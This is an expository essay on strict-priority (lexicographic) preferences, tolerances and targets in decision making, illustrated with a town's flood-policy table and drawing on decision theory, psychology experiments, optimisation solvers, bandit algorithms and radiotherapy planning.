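The assumption behind exchange rates is easier to see when outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility number. Three of the axioms require that the person can compare any two gambles (completeness), prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C (transitivity), and keeps the same preference between two gambles when a third is mixed into both in the same proportion (independence).

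Strict priority violates the fourth axiom, continuity. Suppose a resident prefers a safe town with a new library to a safe town without one, and prefers either to a deadly flood. Continuity implies that the resident would accept some small enough chance of a flood in return for the library.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 what follows if preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but continuity is dropped. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his result. Each outcome gets a list of utilities, and the person compares the expected values of the lists in strict order of priority. Under those three axioms, this is the only alternative to a single utility number, so a decision maker who accepts them and denies that safety has an exchange rate is committed to strict priority.

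Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom that fixes it at two, and call it Safety First. It concerns one catastrophic outcome, written $o^{\dagger}$. For any gambles $p$ and $q$ that cannot lead to it, and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1 - \varepsilon)\,p \prec q$$

The symbol $\prec$ means "is worse than". Adding any chance of catastrophe to $p$ makes it worse than $q$, however good $p$ is and however poor $q$ is. If this axiom holds, and continuity still holds for gambles that avoid the catastrophe, the first utility measures the probability of safety and the second measures everything else. The intended application is AI safety, for example a system whose usefulness counts only if it stays inside a closed test environment.

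The axiom applies directly only when one of the two gambles is completely safe, but combined with independence it also affects choices between two risky gambles. Suppose plan A avoids catastrophe with probability 99% and plan B with probability 98%. Both include a 1% chance of catastrophe, and independence allows the council to remove that shared part from each. This leaves a version of A with no risk and a version of B with a 1 in 99 risk. By Safety First, the council must prefer A, whatever else the plans deliver. The same steps work if B's probability of safety is 98.9999%, so the plans' other results count only when both are exactly equally safe.

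Critics of strict priority take this as a reason to reject the axiom. Nearly everything a town does slightly changes the probability of a fatal accident. Building a library, for example, puts more lorries on the road to deliver materials. Exact ties would almost never occur, so the second utility would almost never affect the choice. Individuals don't follow strict priority either. People cross a road to buy a newspaper, which would make no sense if death were a catastrophe in the sense of the axiom and staying indoors were even slightly safer.

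Shakerinava and colleagues accept part of this. They write that strict priority suits only cases in which objectives "cannot be traded off", and that such cases may be uncommon in practice. This limits the axiom to a special kind of catastrophe and leaves open whether any real risk is of that kind.

Exact ties are common in some problems. Shakerinava and colleagues describe an agent that has to reach a target on a map with an unsafe region. The first objective is to minimize risk, which is the share of the path that lies inside the region, and the second is to minimize the path's length. Many paths go around the region and tie at zero risk, so strict priority picks the shortest of those. With a fixed penalty for risk instead, the agent may cut through the corner of the region to save distance. Here strict priority gives the same result as a ban on entering the region, which few people would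 find absurd.

John Rawls relied on a similar point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the best-known use of strict priority in political philosophy. He ranked equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, above the principles for distributing income and opportunity. A society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, never in exchange for wealth. Rawls saw that a strict order could prevent every principle below the first from having any effect, but he argued that liberty can come first because a society can satisfy that principle and then move on to the next. A demand to maximise total welfare could not come first, because there is no point at which a society has met it.

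Rawls also thought that a strict order could not be exactly right in general. He defended it as a good approximation under special conditions, chiefly in societies that had reached a certain level of development. He first required the *most extensive* system of equal liberties, which is open to the same objection as Safety First, since more money for the courts might always extend someone's liberty slightly. After criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he later changed this to a "fully adequate" scheme, which a society can reach.

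Both replies work only if several options can fully satisfy the top objective. This holds for the paths around the unsafe region and, on Rawls's account, for basic liberties. But in the flood table, no policy scores 100 on safety and only two share the best score, so neither reply helps defend P1 against P3.

Another defence of the axiom is that money also saves lives. If 40 points of savings could pay for ambulances that prevented more deaths than the last point of flood safety, then a safety score that covered the whole town would rank P3 above P1, and strict priority would choose P3. This removes some of the strangest results, but savings then count only for the lives they can save, and habitat counts only if it saves lives or breaks a tie, so strict priority still gives the wrong answer for a council that cares about the riverbank for its own sake.

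### Do people have such preferences?

Experiments show that people often choose as if one objective had priority. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) cites six studies from 1975 to 2007 as "plenty of evidence" for such reasoning. In one of these studies, by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic (1988), participants faced a choice similar to the one between P1 and P3. One road-safety programme would reduce casualties to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 a year for $12 million. About two thirds chose the first.

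Other participants saw the same programmes with one of the costs missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who fills in $40 million for the safer programme would prefer the cheaper one at the actual price of $55 million. By this measure, only about 4% favoured the safer programme. The two groups were answering what should be the same question, but those who had to choose mostly went with the more important objective, while those who had to name a price named a fairly modest one. A person who gave safety strict priority could not have named any price. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use priority as a way of deciding, but poor evidence that they have no exchange rate between safety and money.

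Hüyük and colleagues use a looser rule than strict priority to infer a person's ranked objectives from recorded choices between pairs of options. Their method allows for mistakes and assumes that people are indifferent to small differences on a higher objective. One of their motivating cases is radiation therapy, where a dose high enough to work against a tumour also damages the surrounding tissue. A doctor who gave effectiveness strict priority would accept any amount of damage for the slightest gain against the tumour. Treating small gains as ties makes the ranking a much more believable account of what doctors do.

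Economists use surveys to put a money value on nature, typically by asking how much people would pay to protect a species or habitat, or how much compensation they would accept for losing it. Some respondents refuse to name any sum. In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (1995), Clive Spash and Nick Hanley found that a significant proportion of the people they surveyed would not trade biodiversity for other goods. They concluded that such surveys fail to measure these people's welfare, because the method assumes they would exchange biodiversity for money at some rate.

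Respondents may refuse compensation because they think the polluter should pay or find the question offensive, and still make trade-offs in private life. Spash and Hanley also found that people understood very little of what biodiversity means, so some refusals may reflect confusion about the question rather than fixed preferences. Strict priority is also a far stronger commitment than refusing compensation. Someone who truly ranked habitat above money would spend everything they had to prevent the smallest loss of habitat, and it is hard to find people who live that way. The surveys give a reason not to assume that everyone has an exchange rate for everything, but they don't establish that the people who refuse would accept what a strict order implies.

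A finite set of choices can't show whether the council follows strict priority or uses very unequal weights. If it ranked all nine flood policies exactly as strict priority does, it might have no exchange rate, or it might have weights of 300, 7 and 1. These can be tested by shrinking the loss of safety while the other gains stay the same. With those weights, the council would switch from P1 to P3 once P3's safety score rose above about 94.03, whereas under strict priority it would not switch until the two safety scores were equal. A switch before then would rule out strict priority, but a refusal might only mean that the loss was still too large. If the council would choose P3 over P1 even at the scores in the original table, no strict order with safety first describes what it wants.

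## Tolerances: treating near-ties as ties

A council that would choose P3 over P1 can keep its ranking if it stops letting a single point of safety decide the matter. The usual way is to give each objective a tolerance, also called a slack, which is how far below the best attainable score a policy may fall and still count as tied. The sequential algorithm needs only one change. With $b_k$ again standing for the best score on objective $k$ among the policies still in the running, step $k$ keeps every policy within $t_k$ of it:

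$$X_k = \{x \in X_{k-1} : v_k(x) \ge b_k - t_k\}$$

Setting every $t_k$ to zero gives back the strict order. The table ranks safety first and savings second, with a tolerance on safety only.

| Safety tolerance | Policies kept | Winner | Savings gained per further point of safety lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P1, P2 | P1 | |
| 1 | P1, P2, P3 | P3 | 40 |
| 5 | P1 to P4 | P4 | 2.5 |
| 15 | P1 to P6, P9 | P6 | 1.5 |
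| 25 | All except P8 | P7 | 0.5 |

If a tolerance falls between the values in two rows of the table, the winner is the one in the upper row. A tolerance of 7 admits P9 and a tolerance of 10 admits P5, but neither policy saves as much as P4.

Savings can have a tolerance too, which gives habitat more influence. If the council accepts a loss of up to 10 points on safety and then up to 30 on savings, P5 wins. With suitable tolerances, the same ranking can return any efficient policy. The tolerances for a particular policy are those that set the minimum on each objective except the last at exactly that policy's own score. Every remaining policy is then at least as good on those objectives, so one that also matched or beat it on the last would either dominate it or have identical scores. This works even for the mining firm's mixed site, (4, 4), which no weighted sum selects. A tolerance of 6 on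 the first mineral keeps the site in contention, and it then wins on the second.

A tolerance limits the loss on the top objective in advance. With safety first and a tolerance of 5, the chosen policy is never more than 5 points less safe than the safest one available. But the guarantee of efficiency is slightly weaker than under the strict order, because a tie on the last objective can leave a dominated policy among the survivors. The next section shows how to fix this.

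### Absolute and percentage tolerances in software

Commercial optimisation programs offer this filter as a standard feature. In Gurobi, a widely used solver, the user gives each objective a priority, an absolute tolerance and a relative tolerance. Gurobi's manual page *Multiple Objectives* gives the example of an objective to be minimised whose best value is 100. With an absolute tolerance of 20, the program optimises the next objective over all solutions where the first objective is at most 120. If the user sets both tolerances, the looser one applies. IBM's *Specifying multiple objective problems* describes the same settings for a rival solver.

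The two forms can give different winners. Five per cent of the best safety score is 4.75 points, which makes the minimum acceptable score 90.25, so P4 is eliminated and P3 wins. A percentage tolerance also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the engineers added 100 to every safety score, 5% of the new best score would be 9.75 points, and P4 would win again.

FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions*, a worked example from another solver's documentation, shows the same effect. The first goal is to maximise $5x + 2y - 20$, subject to a limit on $x$ and $y$. The best value is about −4.6, so the permitted deviation of 10% is 0.46. Dropping the constant of 20 would leave the best solution unchanged but raise the best value to 15.4 and the permitted deviation to 1.54.

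Solvers can also add a tolerance that the user did not intend. On problems with whole-number variables, a solver may stop once it has proved that its solution is within a set gap of the best possible. Gurobi lets later passes worsen the earlier objective within this gap. If the user permits a gap of 1% and the lowest cost is 100, later passes may choose solutions costing up to 101. On purely linear problems, Gurobi ignores the relative tolerance and applies the absolute one to the reduced costs of variables, so a setting of 5 does not mean that the objective may worsen by five points. According to the manual, adding a dummy yes-or-no variable gives the usual behaviour, but the computation takes much longer.

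### How an unwanted option changes the choice

Suppose the engineers add a policy P0 that scores 99 on safety, 5 on savings and 5 on habitat. Nobody on the council wants it. But it raises the best safety score to 99, so with a tolerance of 5 the minimum safety score is now 94. P4 drops out and the choice moves to P3, although the scores of P3 and P4 are the same as before.

This can't happen with strict priority or a weighted sum. Under strict priority, P0 would win. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, P0 would total 52 and P4 would still win with 77. Under both methods, adding an option can change the choice only if the new option is chosen. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tolerances lack it, so an official who prefers P3 can get it chosen by adding P0 to the list. The council therefore has to agree on which options are serious before it applies a tolerance.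 Dominated policies do no harm, because they never determine the best score at any step. Any policy that dominates a survivor also survives and scores at least as high.

The tolerance also moves the sharp cutoff that made the strict order look unreasonable, but doesn't remove it. If P4's safety score fell to 89.9, P4 would lose to P3 even with 100 on savings and habitat. Within the tolerance, even a small gain in savings outweighs any difference in safety. If the town had another policy that scored 95 on safety, 69 on savings and 55 on habitat, the filter would still choose P4, giving up five points of safety for one point of savings.

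### Cycles

Comparing policies two at a time can also produce a cycle. Suppose policies A, B and C score (90, 70), (94, 60) and (98, 50) for safety and savings, and the tolerance is 5 points. A and B tie on safety, and A beats B on savings. B and C also tie on safety, and B beats C on savings. But C is 8 points safer than A, so C beats A.

The winner then depends on the order of the pairwise votes. If the council starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. P0 creates the same kind of cycle in the flood table, since P4 beats P3, P3 beats P0 and P0 beats P4. Without P0, P4 beats every other policy.

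The cause is that a series of near-ties can connect two policies that are far apart. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce illustrated this in 1956 with cups of coffee. A drinker can't taste an extra hundredth of a sugar cube, but 400 such steps separate a cup with one cube from a cup with five. Luce defined a *semiorder*, in which $x$ beats $y$ only if its score $f$ is higher by more than a fixed threshold $\sigma$:

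$$x \succ y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(x) > f(y) + \sigma$$

A semiorder has no cycles, because one policy beats another only if it scores higher. Cycles become possible when a second objective decides between policies that the first leaves tied. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) calls this combination a lexicographic semiorder.

Applied to the whole list at once, the filter always reaches a choice. From A, B and C it drops A, which is more than 5 points below the best safety score, and then picks B. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, built a theory of choice on this procedure. They show that it satisfies Reducibility, a weaker condition than independence of irrelevant alternatives. Reducibility requires that any collection of lists has two options $x$ and $y$ such that removing $y$ from a list that contains $x$ never changes the choice.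 For lists drawn from P0, P3 and P4, $x$ can be P0 and $y$ can be P4, because P0 eliminates P4 at the first step whenever both are present. The procedure fails full independence because removing P0 from the list of three changes the choice.

Manzini and Mariotti also prove the converse. If someone's choices from every list that can be drawn from a finite set of options satisfy Reducibility, some sequence of criteria with a tolerance explains them. Any pattern of choices from pairs fits some lexicographic semiorder, because the observer is free to invent the criteria. Choices from longer lists may not fit any. For example, no lexicographic semiorder explains the choices of someone who picks $x$ over $y$ and $x$ over $z$, but $y$ from all three.

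### Tversky's experiments

Tversky's first experiment tested whether people have circular preferences. It used five gambles, with prizes falling from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who mostly took the bigger prize between neighbours but the better chance between the two extremes. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbours, but the better chance in 85% of the choices between the extremes. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and for five the result was statistically significant.

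In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told 36 students that intellect mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, and then tested the 15 whose initial choices fitted the expected pattern. Their choices were circular for about 31% of the triples of applicants. The best-fitting model without cycles predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%. None of the participants had noticed that their choices were circular.

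Tversky selected both the options and the people to bring out cycles, so the experiments can't show how common cycles are. In another group of 36 students, 13 passed the screening test with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in the chance of winning.

Later researchers have also questioned whether the cycles were real. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that the finding remained controversial because of its statistics. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined the data and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of cycles. One difficulty is that a person whose tastes shift between sessions can produce circular averages even if their choices within each session are consistent. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose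 choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

Even if few people choose this way naturally, a council that adopts the rule still faces its consequences. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe the money pump, the standard objection to cycles. A council that has plan C and pays a little to move to B, a little to move to A and a little to return to C ends up where it began, with less money. Most theorists conclude that such preferences are irrational, though some disagree. Filtering the whole list at once avoids this problem. But if proposals arrive one at a time, each can lower safety by another few points, and tolerances can add up similarly within a single policy that acts step by step.

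Sorting safety scores into fixed bands, such as 80 to 89 and 90 to 99, removes the cycles. A, B and C then tie on safety and A wins, whether the council compares them in pairs or together. In the flood table, P4 wins with or without P0. But the edges of the bands are arbitrary, so 89 and 90 count as different while 90 and 99 count as tied. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019), which deals with uncertain scores, instead treats two options as tied if a series of near-ties connects them. With a tolerance of 5, the chain of near-ties in the flood table runs from 95 down to 80, and P6 wins with a safety score 15 points below the best. A fixed target, the subject of the next section, removes the dependence on the best score.

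### Setting the tolerance

Tversky describes an employer who ranks intelligence above experience but treats IQ differences of up to 3 points as ties because the scores are not perfectly reliable. The same idea works for the engineers' safety scores. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The scores of two equally safe policies will then differ by more than $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.8\,s$ only one time in twenty. A tolerance of 5 points would suit errors with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

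This reasoning suits a council that wants strict priority for safety but doubts its figures. Better surveys would shrink the errors, and so the tolerance, until the council chose P1 again. Measurement error therefore gives a council that is sure P1 is safer no reason to choose P4. Even if P1's lead is within the margin of error, it is still some evidence that P1 is safer.

The alternative is to choose the tolerance from the trade-offs the council would accept. Suppose it would give up a point of safety for anything more than 5/3 points of savings, the rate implied by weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The last column of the tolerance table shows that the moves to P3 and P4 both gain more than that per point of safety, but moving on to P6 gains only 1.5. P4 is therefore the right policy, and any tolerance from 5 up to just under 15 selects it.

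The method is this simple only because the rates fall from row to row and habitat plays no part. The answer also holds only for this table. If P0 were on the list, the council would need a tolerance of at least 9 to get P4 back. A council that can state an exchange rate could instead apply it directly to every policy. A tolerance is more useful when people can agree on "no more than five points below the safest" but not on a rate.

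### Learning the scores by trial

When each trial of a policy gives a noisy result, the tolerance can shrink as results come in. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a random reward and tries to find the option with the best average reward. In a lexicographic bandit, each reward is a list of scores on ranked objectives.

Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Lower Bound*, present two algorithms for this problem. The simpler one, LexElim-Out, begins with the top objective. In each round it tries the option it is least certain about, and it discards every option whose average is more than $2c$ below the best, where

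$$c = \sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\,\log\frac{6Kmn}{\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials of the least certain option, $K$ is the number of options, $m$ is the number of objectives and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. The tolerance $2c$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Once only the options tied for best on the first objective remain, the algorithm moves on to the second.

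LexElim-Out finds the strict-priority winner with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guaranteed upper limit on the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between an option and the winner, apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose the flood scores ran from 0 to 1, the noise was as large as that whole range and $\delta$ was 0.05. The limit would then be about 15,000 trials for discarding P7, which is 0.25 less safe than P1, and about 14 million for discarding P3, which is 0.01 less safe. Nearly all the trials would go toward detecting a difference that the council may not care about. LexElim-Out must also be given the number of options that tie exactly at each stage, because no number of trials can prove that two averages are equal.

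The second algorithm, LexElim-In, checks every objective in every round, so a very poor savings score can eliminate an option before the safety results are clear. It requires a number $\lambda$, an upper bound on how much any option can gain over the winner on a lower objective per point of its largest loss on a higher one. In the flood table, P3 makes $\lambda$ 40, so the tolerance on savings would be $(2 + 4\lambda)c = 162c$, far too wide to eliminate anything quickly. P1 also does badly on savings and habitat, so scores on those objectives provide almost no evidence against its rivals. LexElim-In is most useful when the winner also does well on the lower objectives, but in those cases there is less conflict for a ranking to resolve.

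A large bound of this kind also weakens the guarantees in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies options built from pairs, such as a flight and a hotel. The guaranteed limit on total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds, multiplied by a factor that increases with each step down the ranking. With a bound of 40, the factor is 1 for the first objective, 41 for the second and 1,641 for the third.

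*Beyond the Lower Bound* tests its algorithms in simulations with three objectives and 10 to 30 options, averaged over ten runs. LexElim-In needed fewer trials than two single-objective methods, and the difference grew with the number of options. The set-up favoured LexElim-In because the gaps were twice as large on the second and third objectives as on the first. In a run of 10,000 rounds, a single-objective method did well on the first objective but fell further behind at a steady rate on the other two, while both new algorithms improved on all three.

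LexElim-In's guarantee beats the known limit for bandits with one objective, which is surprising when the first objective has strict priority. The speed-up depends on an assumed link between the objectives. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that if scores on different objectives can vary freely, a change on the first objective alone can reverse the winner, so only the gap on that objective affects how many trials are needed. But if the learner knows that one of two options is better on every objective, it can combine the evidence from all of them, and with equal gaps on three objectives, a third as many trials are enough.

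The same paper introduces the OATS algorithm, which needs the fewest trials possible in the limit as the accepted error rate approaches zero. This guarantee assumes that sufficiently small changes in the true scores leave the winner unchanged. If the objectives are not linked, the exact tie between P1 and P2 on safety violates this assumption.

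## Targets: good enough on one objective, then on to the next

A target, also called a threshold, is a fixed score beyond which further improvement no longer counts. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) distinguishes it from a tolerance, which depends on the best score available. In the paper's example, a traveller who asks to arrive within 30 minutes sets a target, while one who asks to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest route allows sets a tolerance.

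To filter policies with targets, the council caps each score at its target and compares the capped scores in priority order. With $\tau_k$ as the target for objective $k$, the capped scores of a policy $x$ are

$$c_k(x) = \min(v_k(x), \tau_k) \ \text{ for } k < m, \qquad c_m(x) = v_m(x)$$

The last objective has no target, because there is nothing further down the list to move on to.

Suppose the council wants a safety score of 85, then a savings score of 40, and then as much habitat as possible. P1 to P5 and P9 meet the safety target, and the other three policies drop out. Of the remaining six, P3, P4, P5 and P9 also meet the savings target. P5 has the best habitat score of these four, so it wins, although no strict order selects it.

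A safety target of 100, which no policy reaches, leaves every safety score unchanged, so the council returns to strict priority and chooses P1. A safety target of 60, which every policy reaches, removes safety from the decision. A target between these extremes sets a level at which the top objective is satisfied and the next one can begin to count, which is what Rawls needed for his ranking of liberty.

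A policy's capped scores do not depend on what else is on the list, which removes two faults of tolerances. The unwanted policy P0, with its safety score of 99, can no longer change the choice between P3 and P4, and comparing policies two at a time never produces a cycle. However, a target does not adjust to what is possible. If a new flood forecast lowered every safety score by 12 points, the best would be 83, so no policy would meet a target of 85 and the council would choose P1 on safety alone. Targets also still have a sharp cutoff. Raising the safety target from 85 to 86 moves the choice from P5 to P4, which lowers the habitat score by 25 points.

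### Any efficient policy can win

As with tolerances, one ranking can return any efficient policy, and the proof is the same. If the target for every objective except the last is the policy's own score, any rival that meets these targets must either have identical scores or score lower on the last objective, because otherwise it would dominate the policy.

The table applies this to the eight efficient flood policies. The ranking is safety, savings, habitat in every row.

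| Safety target | Savings target | Policies that meet both | Best habitat among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 20 | P1 | P1 |
| 95 | 15 | P1, P2 | P2 |
| 94 | 60 | P3 | P3 |
| 90 | 70 | P4 | P4 |
| 85 | 40 | P3, P4, P5, P9 | P5 |
| 80 | 85 | P6 | P6 |
| 70 | 90 | P7 | P7 |
| 60 | 65 | P4, P6, P7, P8, P9 | P8 |

The proof doesn't use the order of the first $m-1$ objectives, and any objective can be last. So if we know only that the council ranks safety first, savings second and habitat third, we can't rule out any efficient policy until the council also states its targets.

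Tercan and Prabhu also point out that when one policy can meet all the targets, the order of the targets does not matter. In the example above, the council would still choose P5 if it checked savings before safety. Engineers call this procedure the epsilon-constraint method, which sets a limit on every objective but one and optimises the remaining one. The choice of which objective to optimise does matter. If the council set targets of 85 for safety and 40 for habitat, then optimised savings, it would choose P4.

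The order of the targets matters when they conflict. No flood policy scores at least 90 on safety and at least 80 on savings. If safety comes first, P1 to P4 meet the safety target, and the choice is P4 because it comes closest to the savings target. If savings come first, P6 and P7 meet the savings target, and the choice is P6 because it is safer.

In a conflict like this, the filter meets targets in order from the top of the list until it comes to one it cannot meet. It then maximises that objective, and the lower objectives only break ties, as they would under strict priority. In the example, habitat has no influence on the choice between P4 and P6. One overambitious target near the top of a long ranking can reduce every objective below it to a tie-breaker.

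The proof also has a practical limit, because its targets are derived from the policy they are meant to select, and a council that already knew that policy would not need a filter. Someone who sets targets without knowing which policies are available will often ask for too much or too little and have to revise the targets after seeing the result.

### Goal programming and its dominated answers

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people seldom maximise anything. They decide what would be satisfactory, look for improvements until they reach it, and then turn to something else. *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) describes goal programming as the usual way to turn this idea into a calculation. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed the method in 1961. The decision maker sets a target for every objective, including the last, and the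 program minimises the deviations from the targets. The *preemptive* form minimises them in strict order of priority.

The simplest version counts only shortfalls:

$$s_k(x) = \max(0,\ \tau_k - v_k(x))$$

Suppose the council sets targets of 85 for safety, 60 for savings and 45 for habitat. Only P4 and P9 meet all three. Both have zero shortfall, so goal programming may return either one. But P4 dominates P9, so returning P9 would miss an improvement on at least one objective that requires no loss on the others. Strict priority has the opposite problem, since it gives up 40 points of savings to gain one point of safety.

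Some versions also penalise scores above the targets, and these do worse. P9 exceeds the three targets by 3, 5 and 0 points, and P4 exceeds them by 5, 10 and 10. If all deviations have equal weight, P9 is closer to the targets than any other policy in the table, so the program chooses it.

Even ambitious targets don't guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two costs. Each must be at least 1, and together they must add up to at least 3. The targets are 0 for the first cost and 3 for the second, so no outcome can meet both. The outcome (1, 3) misses the first target by as little as possible and hits the second exactly, so it is optimal under all the usual forms of goal programming. But (1, 2) is also available, with the same first cost and a lower second one. Similarly, in the flood example with targets of 100, 20 and 10, P1 and its concrete-bank version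 have the same shortfalls, even though P1's planted bank is better for habitat.

Leaving the last objective without a target, as in the capped scores above, makes dominated results rarer but does not rule them out. If the engineers found a version of P5 with a safety score of 87 and the same scores on everything else, the two would tie at a safety target of 85, and P5 could still be chosen even though it is dominated. A sole winner is always efficient, because any policy that dominated it would do at least as well at every step and so would at least tie with it.

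Ogryczak and Lahoda call this the most serious weakness of goal programming. When targets are within reach, they write, "we receive exactly what we ask for", even if something better was available. People usually choose targets before they know what is possible, so a target that turns out to be easy to meet may have been set too low, rather than at the point where benefits end. P9 would be as good as P4 if the council gained nothing from extra safety, savings or habitat beyond its targets.

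### A final pass, and reference points

The simplest repair is a final pass. Among the policies that remain tied after the targets, the council compares the uncapped scores in priority order. P4 then beats P9 because it is safer. The whole procedure is one strict order over a list that contains every objective twice:

$$\min(v_1, \tau_1),\ \dots,\ \min(v_m, \tau_m),\ v_1,\ \dots,\ v_m$$

The winner is always efficient. If $y$ dominates $x$, then $y$ is at least as good on all $2m$ entries and better on at least one uncapped entry, so $y$ ranks above $x$.

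Ogryczak (1997), in *Preemptive Reference Point Method*, reaches the same result within goal programming. The method first reduces the shortfalls in priority order and then increases the surpluses, the amounts by which scores exceed their targets. In a program that minimises deviations, this means giving surpluses a negative weight, so that exceeding a target lowers the quantity being minimised. Goal programmers had traditionally assumed that all weights were positive or zero. In the example with two costs, the change makes (1, 2) the only solution.

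Ogryczak proves that the method always returns an efficient option, and that this option meets all the targets whenever any option does. He also proves that the method can return any efficient option if the targets are set to that option's scores. The proofs don't require the set of options to be smooth or convex, so they also hold for a short table or a list of yes-or-no choices.

The objectives may be ranked differently for surpluses than for shortfalls. With targets of 85, 40 and 50, P4 and P5 meet every target. If extra safety comes first in the second round, P4 is chosen, and if extra habitat comes first, P5 is chosen. The ranking therefore matters again once all the targets are met, even though it made no difference while the council was checking them. Ogryczak allows two orders because the importance of reaching a target need not match the interest in exceeding it. A council might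 insist on a safety score of 85 before anything else and still prefer to use any remaining room for the riverbank.

Ogryczak's worked example is an advertising budget. Each $1,000 reaches 10,000 people a month on television and 7,500 on radio. In order of priority, the managers want to spend no more than $100,000, reach at least 750,000 people, keep television spending below $70,000, and then reach as many people as possible. The answer is $70,000 for television and $30,000 for radio, which reaches 925,000. A goal program with only positive weights treats every person beyond 750,000 as a deviation to be reduced, so it puts the whole $100,000 into radio to hit 750,000 exactly. The radio plan isn't dominated, because it spends less on television, so a weight with the wrong sign can produce an efficient plan that the managers would be unlikely to choose.

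Andrzej Wierzbicki's original reference point method, from 1982, has no ranking at all. Written for scores where higher is better, it chooses the policy that maximises

$$\min_k \lambda_k\,(v_k - \tau_k) \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k - \tau_k)$$

The numbers $\lambda_k$ put the objectives on a common scale, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number that breaks ties in favour of efficient policies. The first term is the policy's worst position relative to any target. If the council sets the targets at the best scores in the table, 95, 90 and 95, and gives all three objectives the same scale, P8 wins because its largest shortfall is 35, while P4's is 40. But P8 is the least safe policy on the list, and the council ranks safety first. Ogryczak's preemptive version with the same targets returns P1, because no policy can meet all three targets together and strict priority then decides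 the choice.

The two methods can disagree even without a ranking. Suppose one option misses two targets by a point each and beats a third by ten, while another misses one target by a point and hits the other two exactly. Their worst shortfalls are equal, so with equal weights Wierzbicki's formula scores the first option higher because of its large surplus. Ogryczak's method chooses the second, which has only one miss, because it counts surpluses only once the shortfalls are as small as possible.

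### Ranked goals in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy is probably the most developed use of ranked targets. A treatment plan sets the directions and strengths of the beams that irradiate a tumour. The goals are a high dose to the tumour and low doses to nearby organs, such as the rectum and bladder. Doctors measure dose in grays (Gy).

Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, notes that physicians often state their wishes as goals. A doctor might ask for at least a 90% chance of controlling the tumour and at most a 5% chance of complications in each organ. Goal programming fits this way of talking, but Craft describes two problems with it. If a plan meets all the goals, the doctor will want to know whether a better one exists, but the program isn't set up to search for it. If no plan meets them all, the doctor will want to know which goals to give up.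 Ranking the goals determines which to give up, and a final pass searches for a better plan when all the goals can be met.

The Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam has used both since 2010, in a program called Erasmus-iCycle. By late 2014 the program was planning treatment for about 600 patients a year. *Automatic Configuration of Fast Automated Multi-Objective Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy* (van Haveren, 2021) describes how it works. Clinicians write a "wish-list" for each type of cancer, made up of limits that no plan may break, followed by ranked goals, each with a target. They tune the list on five to ten earlier patients until the plans look right, and then apply it unchanged to new patients.

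The program goes through the list twice, in priority order. On the first pass, it finds the lowest dose it can achieve for each goal in turn. If that dose plus 3% is within the target, it sets the limit at the target, which leaves more room for later goals. Otherwise, it sets the limit 3% above the lowest dose. With a target of 10 and a lowest possible value of 15, for example, the limit becomes 15.45. On the second pass, it lowers each dose as far as the other limits allow. Apart from the 3%, this is the doubled list from the previous section.

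The same organ can appear more than once, with a lenient target near the top and a strict one further down. The town could likewise ask for a safety score of 80, then savings of 60, then safety of 90, and then as much habitat as possible. P3, P4, P6 and P9 pass the first two steps, P3 and P4 pass the third, and P4 does better on habitat. This list puts the first 80 points of safety before savings and the next ten after it, which a plain ranking of objectives cannot do.

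Targets make medical sense because, as van Haveren notes, lowering the dose to an organ below a certain level does little good. But that level varies from patient to patient, and nobody can know it beforehand. The targets on a wish-list are therefore reference values for a whole group of patients, which is a good reason to keep improving a plan after it has met them.

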